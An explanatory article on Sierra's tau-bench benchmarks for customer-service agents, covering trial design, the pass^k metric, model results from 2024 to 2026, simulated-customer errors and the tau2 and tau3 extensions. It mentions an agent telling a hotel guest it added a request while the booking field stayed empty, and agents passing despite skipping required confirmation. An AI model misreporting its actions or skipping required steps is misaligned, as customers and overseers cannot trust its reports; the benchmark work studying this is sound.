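# Sierra's tau-bench benchmark for agent reliability and its use by AI labs

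## What tau-bench tests and how it grades an agent

Tau-bench (τ-bench), short for Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark, tests AI agents on customer-service work. Sierra published it in June 2024. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools as well as writing messages. During the test, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database, for instance by cancelling an order. A program then compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. Because the customer is simulated, researchers can run the same task many times. The benchmark's best-known measure, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), is the chance that the agent succeeds on all k tries of a task.

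Sierra sells the kind of agent that the benchmark tests. Its founders are Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Clay Bavor, formerly an executive at Google. *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million* (Robison, 2024) reported the company's launch. A typical job for one of its agents is to open a ticket for a customer who wants to return an item for a refund, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Sierra's new benchmark shows most LLMs fail* (2024). In November 2026, Taylor and Bavor announced a funding round that valued Sierra at $30 billion. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) reports more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue. According to the same source, the company charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem, instead of usage, so it has a direct reason to care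 how often its agents fail.

Shunyu Yao, Noah Shinn, Pedram Razavi and Karthik Narasimhan wrote the paper. Narasimhan, a computer science professor at Princeton, says in his short biography, *Karthik Narasimhan*, that he was Sierra's head of research from 2023 to 2025. Yao was his doctoral student, as Yao's Princeton page from May 2024 shows, and did the work during an internship. Yao later joined OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent bets its AI future on 28-year-old from OpenAI* (2026).

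### The argument for a new benchmark

In the post announcing Sierra's *τ-Bench*, Narasimhan argued that an agent serving real customers has to gather information over a long exchange, partly from the person and partly from the company's software. It also has to follow rules specific to one business that it could not have guessed, and behave consistently over millions of conversations. Narasimhan argued that existing agent benchmarks, including WebArena, SWE-bench and AgentBench, left most of this out because the human in them speaks only once and because they report average performance but not reliability.

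The complaint about a single round needs some care. In SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agent may take many steps. But it has all the information from the human at the start, and nobody answers questions along the way. Someone who wants to book a flight behaves differently. In an example that VentureBeat used to explain the point, the customer says only that they want a flight, and the agent has to ask for the two cities, then the date, then the preferred time of departure. (Yao and Narasimhan were hardly attacking a rival here, since both had helped to write SWE-bench.)

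Researchers on dialogue systems had also been building simulated customers for years, mostly from hand-written rules. In *τ-bench*, the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make the simulation much more useful. A language model can repeatedly play the same customer with the same request but phrase it differently each time, as a test of consistency requires.

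Yao told the Latent Space podcast that consistency matters more for some tasks than others. Someone looking for a mathematical proof can try a hundred times and needs only one success. Customer service may be much easier, but the agent has to get it right 99 times out of a hundred, and quickly.

The argument also helped Sierra promote its own agents. Right after reporting the poor scores of simple agents, its announcement described Sierra's agents, which add supervising models and more structured instructions, but gave no tau-bench score for them. That is a reason to read the announcement as partly an advertisement. It is not a reason to doubt the benchmark itself, because Sierra released the code and tasks for anyone to run.

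### One trial, step by step

A trial is one complete run of a task, from the customer's first message to the grade. It takes place in a domain, which is a simulated business with its own database, tools, policy and tasks. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an airline customer wants to change her latest reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day.

Before the conversation starts, the agent receives descriptions of its tools and the domain policy, which contains the rules it must follow. It cannot see the database directly. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. It follows instructions, hidden from the agent, describing who the customer is, what they want and how they talk. In one airline task, the customer is concise and wants the agent to cancel her flight and book another if the airline will not change it. The original experiments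 used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the simulator. The default in Sierra's public *τ-bench* code later became GPT-4o, so scores from different dates may come from conversations with different simulator models.

At every turn the agent either writes to the customer or makes a tool call, a structured request that reads or changes data. In the airline example, it first looks up the reservation and learns that the customer bought a basic economy ticket at six o'clock the previous evening. It is now three in the afternoon, 21 hours later. Under the policy, nobody can modify a basic economy ticket, but a customer can cancel one within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The customer tells the agent to cancel, the agent calls the cancellation tool, and the reservation's status changes in the database.

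The tools are Python functions, and the same call on the same database always gives the same result. The customer's replies vary because Yao and colleagues set the simulator's temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 1.0. They set the agent's to 0. They describe this setup as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who acts step by step on a world they can see only in part. The state of that world consists of the database and the customer. The agent learns about the database from the output of its tools and about the customer from what the customer writes. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

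The trial ends when the simulator sends a stop signal. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. With GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 as the customer, one retail task cost about 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the customer. Nearly all of the agent's cost was for input, mainly the long policy and the tool descriptions.

The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, if an agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership status and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

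Yao and colleagues left out two techniques for building agents because a real agent gets one chance with each customer, who will not wait long for an answer. Shinn had earlier worked on one of them, in which agents reflect on a failed attempt and try again, and Yao on the other, in which agents explore many lines of thought before they act.

### The retail and airline domains

The first release had two domains. Retail has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Airline has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 American cities. The agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the database.

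Retail customers want to cancel or modify orders that have not shipped, return or exchange goods that have arrived, correct an address or get information. The retail rules are short. A customer can exchange an item only for another version of the same product, such as a water bottle in a different colour, and can return or exchange goods from a delivered order only once. If an agent exchanges one item as soon as the customer mentions it, it cannot then return or exchange a second item from the same order that the customer brings up later. The airline rules are longer and more arbitrary. They cover how a customer may combine payment methods, how many bags travel free and which bookings the airline will change or cancel, and several depend on both membership tier and cabin class.

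Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy matters in each domain by deleting it from the agent's prompt. In retail, the success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest of the twelve models they tried, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. In airline, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o could therefore get most of its retail successes through common sense and competent tool use. This makes a good retail score weak evidence that an agent follows written rules, and an airline score is better evidence.

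Yao and colleagues built each domain in three stages. First, they designed the database structure, tools and policy by hand, as simplified copies of real ones. Next, they had GPT-4 write code to generate the database entries in bulk, and fixed small bugs in the code themselves. Finally, they wrote the tasks by hand, taking the most care at this stage because the grading works only if each task has exactly one correct final database.

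If the customer's instructions don't specify how she wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next. The two trials will then leave the database in different states, even though the agent made no mistake in either. To remove such gaps, the researchers drafted the instructions, then repeatedly ran a trial with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation and revised the wording until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times with the same model and inspected each task on which it rarely or never succeeded.

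Some tasks still contained errors. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail trials and found that four had failed because of a typo or ambiguity in the instructions, which they then fixed. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* later kept only a curated subset of the 50 airline tasks.

### The grade

No person or language model judges the conversation. A program computes a reward, which is either 1 or 0:

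r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the task's one correct database. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the information the task requires. The program multiplies the two factors, so an agent that fails either condition scores 0.

In one retail task from the paper, for example, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief in her messages. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available, and her instructions are to mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

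The rule about delivered orders lets her have the return or the exchange, but not both. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 back, and the exchange would save her $41.64, so the return is the right choice. The answer key contains one change to the database and two strings of text, "54.04" and "41.64". The change is the return of that bottle from that order, with the refund going to a particular credit card. The table applies the rule to some ways the conversation might go.

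| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle to the right card and states both sums | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle to the right card but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both sums, then exchanges the bed and the chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both sums, then sends the refund to a different payment method | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both sums and returns the bottle without asking her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

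The agent can look up any number of records, in any order, and use any tone without affecting its grade. The check on information is a plain text match, so an agent that rounds the second figure to "about $42" fails.

The last row of the table shows the scheme's main weakness, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent makes such a change. An agent that skips this step breaks the rule but still passes, because it leaves the database in the correct state. A reward of 1 is therefore necessary for good conduct but may not be sufficient, and the pass rate can overstate how well an agent follows its policy. The researchers suggest that later versions could use a language model to check whether the agent kept particular rules. Sierra's announcement says a finer measure might also cover tone and style.

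Automatic grading is cheap, instant and gives the same result every time. Human graders are slow and disagree with one another, and a test that repeats each task many times would need many of them. Yao told Latent Space that a good benchmark has to balance being easy to grade automatically, close to real use and possible to build at scale. He faulted WebShop, his own earlier benchmark for online shopping, for relying on synthetic tasks. Tau-bench is open to the same criticism, because its customers, orders and flights are all invented and its policies are simpler than those of a real shop or airline.

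Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have introduced some implicit bias by tuning the customer's instructions based on how a GPT-4 Turbo agent behaved. They do not say in which direction. Flawed tasks that GPT-4 Turbo passed were probably more likely to go unnoticed, because the researchers looked hardest at the tasks it failed.

The simulated customer has weaknesses too. It can reason badly or lose track of its instructions, and it does not know the company's rules. In one retail trial, the customer approved the exchange of a single item without knowing that the order allowed only one exchange. The agent went ahead, and the trial failed. Although the customer had agreed to the exchange, Yao and colleagues argue that it is the agent's job to warn customers, because real customers do not know the policy either and have no duty to.

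## The pass^k metric and the evidence on consistency

Pass@k and pass^k both measure an agent's success over repeated trials of a task, but they can give nearly opposite results for the same agent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent trials succeeds, averaged over tasks. It suits code generation, where a programmer can generate many candidate programs, test them automatically and keep one that works. In customer service nobody filters out the failures, because each customer gets one conversation. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k independent trials succeed, again averaged over tasks. Both measures equal the average success rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

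### Estimating the two measures

To estimate them, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. If C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, the estimates are:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)]

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, and the second gives the share that contain at least one success. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials of a task. Of the 70 possible groups of four trials, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Only two trials failed, so every group of four includes a success, and pass@4 is 100%.

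The "plug-in" estimate raises the observed success rate to the power of k, which here gives (6/8)^4, or about 32%. It is too high on average, because a lucky run of successes raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky run lowers it. The formula above has no such bias and works for a benchmark with a hundred tasks, but it is extremely noisy for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a system for testing agents on simulated users, has an example with eight successes in ten trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight straight successes. For that agent, the formula's estimates average 17% over many repetitions of the ten trials, but a single repetition gives 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine and 100% after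 ten.

### What the average hides

Nobody can work out pass^8 from the average success rate alone, because it also depends on how success is spread over the tasks. Here are three imaginary agents with the same average:

| Spread of success | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 61% of the time | 61% | 2% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 22% of the time | 61% | 50% |
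| 61% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 61% | 61% |

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.2% on retail tasks in a single trial and just under 25% on pass^8. Its pass^8 score would have been 2% if it were equally good at every task, and 61.2% if it were perfectly consistent, like the third agent. The gap between pass^1 and pass^8 comes entirely from tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The gap on any one task is at most 65 percentage points, which occurs when the agent succeeds about 74% of the time. GPT-4o's average gap was more than 36 points, so its results must have varied on over half of the retail tasks.

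Sierra's announcement described the figure as a 25% chance of resolving eight cases of the same issue with different customers. That is correct for an issue picked at random from the benchmark, but not for a typical issue, because GPT-4o's chance was close to 100% on some issues and close to zero on others. The phrase "different customers" also overstates how much the trials vary. All eight replay one customer with the same order, wishes and temperament, and only the wording changes, whereas eight real customers with the same problem would differ in more ways.

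If eight customers contact a company with eight unrelated issues, the chance that GPT-4o resolves them all is 0.61^8, or about 2%. That probability and the total number of customers it fails depend only on its average success rate. pass^k also reflects whether the failures fall on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developers can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but they can do neither if the failures change from run to run.

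### The 2024 results

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Meta, running each task at least three times for the main results. GPT-4o scored highest in both domains, with 61.2% in retail and 35.2% in airline. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus nearly matched it in airline, at 34.7%, but scored only 44.2% in retail. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% in retail and 10.8% in airline. All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

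The agent's temperature was 0, so most of the variation between trials probably began with the customer's wording. If an agent behaves differently when a customer rewords the same request, reducing the agent's own randomness will not fix the inconsistency.

Most of the agents used function calling, in which the model has built-in support for tool calls. Function calling worked better than prompting the model to write its actions as text. Text prompts worked better when they also asked the model to write its reasoning before each action. Giving function-calling agents a "think" tool did not help, perhaps because the models had not been trained to use one.

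To find out why GPT-4o failed, the researchers read its failed retail trials and attributed 36 of them to the agent:

- In about 55%, it gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent failed to find the one lamp in the inventory that fitted.
- In 25%, it took the wrong kind of action, usually because it had missed a rule, such as the limit of one exchange per order.
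- In 19%, it did only part of what the customer asked. One customer wanted to correct the address on all of her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

GPT-4o also succeeded less often on tasks that required more changes to the database. This analysis used one trial per task, so it can explain why GPT-4o failed but not why its results varied between runs of the same task.

The experiment of deleting the policy, which cost GPT-4o 22 points in airline and only four in retail, gave a different result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model lost 5.5 points in retail but barely one in airline, from 10.8% to 9.6%. It seems to have got almost nothing from the airline rules even when it had them. (GPT-4o's starting score in this experiment was 33.2%, two points below its main airline result.)

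### Does the gap persist in 2026?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent test, Thinkingbox, which was built at Microsoft and is designed much like tau-bench. It has 507 tasks in five fictional businesses: a retailer, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

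Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.50%, but its pass^20 score was 47.53%. The table compares it with five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi-K3.

| Model | pass^1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks with the same result all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% | 34% |
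| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 20.1% | 88.6% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% | 75% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% | 20% |

The pass^20 column shows the share of tasks that a model passed in all 20 trials, which is what the unbiased formula gives when k equals the number of trials. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate instead, because the unbiased one scores a task with 19 successes as zero and so hardly separates weak models. Their figures are therefore mostly higher than the table's, such as 30.62% for GPT-5.4. But their 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 is the stricter count, exactly 241 of 507 tasks, so comparing it with their other published figures understates the model's lead.

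Every model in the table still scores considerably lower on pass^20 than on a single trial, but the size of the drop now varies widely. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same average, yet Claude Opus 5 passes nearly twice as many tasks in all twenty trials. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of the six models on a single trial and second on pass^20. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models from their makers in the table, are also much more consistent than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o lost more than half of its 61% by the eighth trial, while Claude Opus 5 kept about 70% of a similar average over twenty. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that consistency has improved.

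Part of that consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra never passed 147 of the tasks, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4 and 31 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 passed almost every task at least once in twenty tries, but passed only about an eighth of them every time.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, published in August 2026, has an even closer pair. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 37.91% and 37.66%, but their pass^20 scores were 13.81% and 3.16%. (The later version of the paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 a lower average, 32.09%.)

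Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the test itself. Li and colleagues counted software errors, such as a failed connection to a model, as failed trials, and a single error is enough to prevent a run of twenty successes. They also used two language models to look for messages in which the simulated user said something its instructions did not support. These models flagged 10.35% of the user's follow-up messages in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.71% in conversations with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of such flags, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, the simulated user's unsupported statements may explain a little of the difference between the two agents.

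Smaller tests also show a gap between single-trial and repeated success. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks models as in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67 on a single trial and 0.58 on pass^3. GPT-5.2 scores slightly higher on a single trial (0.68) but lower on pass^3 (0.53). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that tasks passed on 19.3% of individual runs and 13.8% of five-run sequences. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time.

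### Princeton's measures of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton define reliability more broadly, with consistency as one of four parts. The others are robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results), and safety, which covers rule violations and the harm they cause. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

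They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 of tau-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files. Each agent attempted each task five times. They measured the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. They also measured whether an agent took the same actions in the same order and used similar amounts of computing. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but vary the order.

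The formula corrects an earlier version that, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. The average score in the older results is therefore the share of tasks with five identical outcomes. In the airline results that Princeton posted before the correction, the most accurate agent succeeded in 83.1% of runs and had five identical outcomes on 77% of tasks, so its pass^5 was between 65% and 77%. Another agent succeeded in 78.5% of runs but had five identical outcomes on only half the tasks, which puts its pass^5 between 38% and 50%. As in Thinkingbox, these results on tau-bench's own tasks show that two agents with similar average success rates can differ greatly in how often they repeat a success.

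Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability overall, with moderate improvement on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

The Princeton group's conclusion depends heavily on how it measures consistency. Because constant failure counts as perfect consistency, a weak model can start with a high score and have little room to improve. On the combined leaderboard in Princeton's tracker, an agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, and one that succeeds 80.0% of the time scores 0.85. Pass^k would separate them sharply, since the first agent's pass^k can never exceed 16.7%. The group wanted a measure that does not simply reward ability, which is reasonable for someone deciding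 how far to trust an agent's behaviour. But an agent that reliably fails is no use to a customer who wants a refund, so pass^k is more relevant in that case.

Rabanser and colleagues also defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent. But current models are well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and two models with equal accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. The Thinkingbox results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 illustrate this difference.

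### Bare models and supervised products

All of these experiments test a model in a fairly simple scaffold (the prompts and code that turn it into an agent). Companies can add much more, such as a second model that reviews each action or code that blocks a forbidden refund. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce very different results. Sierra said in its 2024 announcement that the supervising models in its own agents kept the agents' performance "consistent and predictable".

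The high pass@20 scores partly support this objection. GPT-5.4 solved 91% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a supervisor that could recognise a bad attempt in time would have many good ones to choose from.

Recognising a bad attempt is the hard part, because customer service has no equivalent of a programmer's automatic tests. Microsoft gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. A supervisor that reads only the conversation would miss the error. Li and colleagues analysed almost 80,000 failed trials and found that in 81% of them, the conversation had apparently finished and the agent had changed at least one record. A useful supervisor would therefore have to check the records. To catch a wrong change before it took effect, it would also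 have to work out the right one, which requires much of the same reasoning about policies and data that the agent got wrong.

Supervision may well narrow the gap, but Sierra's announcement gave no scores to show it, so the claim that its supervision fixes the problem still rests on Sierra's word. Sierra also has a commercial interest in the finding that simple agents are unreliable, and Microsoft sells agent software too. The Princeton researchers have no such product and found inconsistency on the same airline tasks, so the evidence that bare models are inconsistent does not come only from companies that sell agent software.

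## Tau2-bench and the versions that followed

In the retail and airline domains, the simulated customer can only talk, and the agent makes every change itself. In technical support, the company's agent often can't change the settings on a customer's phone, so the customer has to find the right setting and change it. Tau2-bench (τ²-bench), which Sierra released in June 2025, tests agents on this kind of work. It keeps the two older domains, with revised tasks, and adds a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement dual control.

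### A customer with tools

The telecom agent has 13 tools for looking up and changing customer accounts, phone lines and plans. The customer has 30, which read or change the settings of a simulated phone. Some problems require both sets of tools. For example, the agent may have to enable roaming on the customer's line before the phone can roam.

Yao and colleagues modelled the original test as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the world it acts on. Tau2-bench uses the decentralized version, or Dec-POMDP, in which the agent and the customer each choose actions based on what they have seen. The state consists of the company's database, the phone and the conversation history. On each turn, one of them either sends the other a message or calls one of its own tools, and only the caller sees the tool's result. The two share a single reward,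 which in telecom depends on whether the customer's problem is solved.

In one example, a customer's phone has shown "No Service" for hours. Airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose, but neither the agent nor the customer knows this. The agent looks up his account, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he can see any signal bars. The customer uses a tool to check the phone's network status, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He mentions only airplane mode and the missing signal, which is what the agent asked about. The agent tells him to turn airplane mode off, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and has him reinsert it, which fixes the phone. An agent that could read the phone itself would have seen the SIM problem at the first check.

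The simulated customer is a language model with 30 tools, so it might fix the phone without the agent's help. To prevent this, Barres and colleagues instruct it to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to refuse requests to do several things at once. The tools also let it look up facts it would otherwise have to invent, such as the state of the phone's signal.

### How a program builds the tasks

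Yao and colleagues wrote the retail and airline tasks by hand and searched for ambiguities by reading conversations. For telecom, Barres and colleagues defined a set of individual faults and had a program combine them. Each fault comes with three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for instance by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, such as switching airplane mode off. The agent or the customer must have these tools.
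- Assertion functions check the result, for instance whether the phone's service status is "connected".

The faults fall into 15 groups, and those within a group are alternatives or cannot occur together. To make a task, the program picks at most one fault from each group and joins their functions. John Smith's task combines two faults. This method produces 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues sampled 114. The sample is balanced across three kinds of complaint (no service, faulty mobile data and faulty picture messages) and includes tasks with two to nine faults.

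A program can check such a task without running a conversation. It creates the faults, applies the solution functions and confirms that every assertion is true. It also confirms that the problem remains until the last solution function has run. John Smith's phone, for example, must still have no service after airplane mode is turned off but before the SIM card is back in place. For a hand-written task, people have to judge whether the expected final database is correct.

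The check proves that a solution exists, but not that the customer's instructions are clear or that an agent following the written policy would reach that solution. Sierra later had to correct some telecom tasks as well as older ones, according to its *τ³-Bench* announcement. Telecom grading uses only the assertions, so an agent can take any route to a working phone, but it may also pass after making an unnecessary change to the customer's account. The full database comparison used in retail and airline would catch such a change.

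### The 2025 results

Barres and colleagues tested four models, running each task four times with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. As the agent, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 74% of retail trials, 56% of airline trials and 34% of telecom trials. In telecom, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 42% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well in telecom as in airline on a single trial. But across the models, pass^k fell faster in telecom as k increased, which means the models were less consistent there.

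The low telecom scores could come from difficulty in diagnosing the fault or in guiding the customer. To separate the two, the researchers reran the telecom tasks without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and control of every tool, including those on the customer's phone. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower, and o4-mini 25 points lower, when they had to guide a customer than when they worked alone. In another experiment, the agent had a customer but also received the complete list of correct tool calls. Both models did better than in the normal test, especially o4-mini, so diagnosis was also part of the difficulty.

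The 18- and 25-point differences probably overstate somewhat how much communicating with the customer hurts the agent's performance. Removing the customer also removes the customer's mistakes, and the agent learns from the written summary what counts as success.

Success was close to zero on tasks that required more than seven actions. Working alone raised the agents' success rate by 30 to 40 points on shorter tasks but by less than 20 on the longest, so they usually failed at long repairs even when they controlled the phone themselves. Every task with more than eight actions concerns picture messages, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of problem type.

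Agents' performance also depended on how the customer was described to the simulator. Agents did better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. With no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

These results show what models could do in early 2025. GPT-5 later scored 90% in telecom, as Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) report in *τ-Voice*.

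### Errors by the simulated customer

An agent can also fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake. To measure how often this happens, Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles. They classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, such as when the customer asked for something that contradicted its goal.

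| Domain | Conversations | Any error | Critical error | Perfect agent's pass^1 | Perfect agent's pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% | 87% | 57% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% | 88% | 60% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% | 94% | 78% |

The last two columns are calculated scores for an agent that never makes a mistake, assuming that the customer's critical errors occur at random across trials. In retail, these errors would lower its score by 12 points on a single trial and 40 points on pass^4. If the errors always affected the same tasks, its pass^4 would stay at 88%. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, so a low pass^k in the older domains partly reflects an unreliable customer.

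Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the customer's tools. The fall in total errors is large enough to be convincing, but the fall in critical errors, from six in 50 retail conversations to three in 50 telecom ones, could be due to chance. A newer simulator model may also reduce errors. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the customer in a later banking domain, and reviewers found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. At that rate, a perfect agent's pass^4 would be about 92%.

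### Simulated and human customers

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. Two 2026 studies tested for this by having people play the customer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to act as users in the 165 original retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with them. It did better with most of the general-purpose models tested as simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The simulators were more cooperative than people and tended to give all their details at once. When GPT-4o simulated the user, about 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of the human messages, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of the human ones.

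Some of the gap may come from participants' mistakes rather than from the simulators being too easy. The participants were playing a role from a script, and the agent can fail if a person forgets one of the requests.

Participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded, and they often disagreed with the automatic grade. They judged 70.6% of the conversations graded 0 to be successful, and 33% of those graded 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grade misses much of what matters to customers. That seems right about satisfaction, but the disagreement does not show that the grades are wrong, because customers cannot see the database. A customer may, for example, be happy with a refund that the policy forbids.

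In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model playing the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, the retail success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of a few points between two published scores may therefore mean little if different models played the customer.

They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 retail tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had failed the hardest tasks in all five runs with a simulated customer, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with the Americans. Some of this discrepancy is expected, because five runs measure difficulty only roughly.

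The same study found that the agent's success rate differed widely between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the latter figure comes from only 22 participants. A benchmark cannot detect such differences if every customer in it writes like the same language model.

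Both studies focus on average success rather than pass^k. Both also use domains in which the customer only talks, so they don't show how closely a telecom customer with tools resembles a real one. The simulated customer gets an exact reading whenever it checks the phone, while a real customer might look at the wrong icon. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that tau2-bench does not explicitly model the knowledge gap between experts and novices.

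### Tau3-bench: bank documents and phone calls

Sierra released tau3-bench in March 2026. It corrected older tasks and added a banking domain, from the tau-Knowledge project, and a voice version of the existing domains, called tau-Voice.

In the earlier domains, the agent receives the whole policy at the start. The banking agent has to search 698 documents about the bank's products and procedures, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding them. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and then raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to work out that it should request the increase first.

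At launch, GPT-5.2 had the best single-trial result, 25.5%, and no system exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the highest score rose only to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so most failures were not due to trouble finding information. The models often misunderstood how the bank's rules and products affected one another.

Scores have since doubled. At the start of December 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

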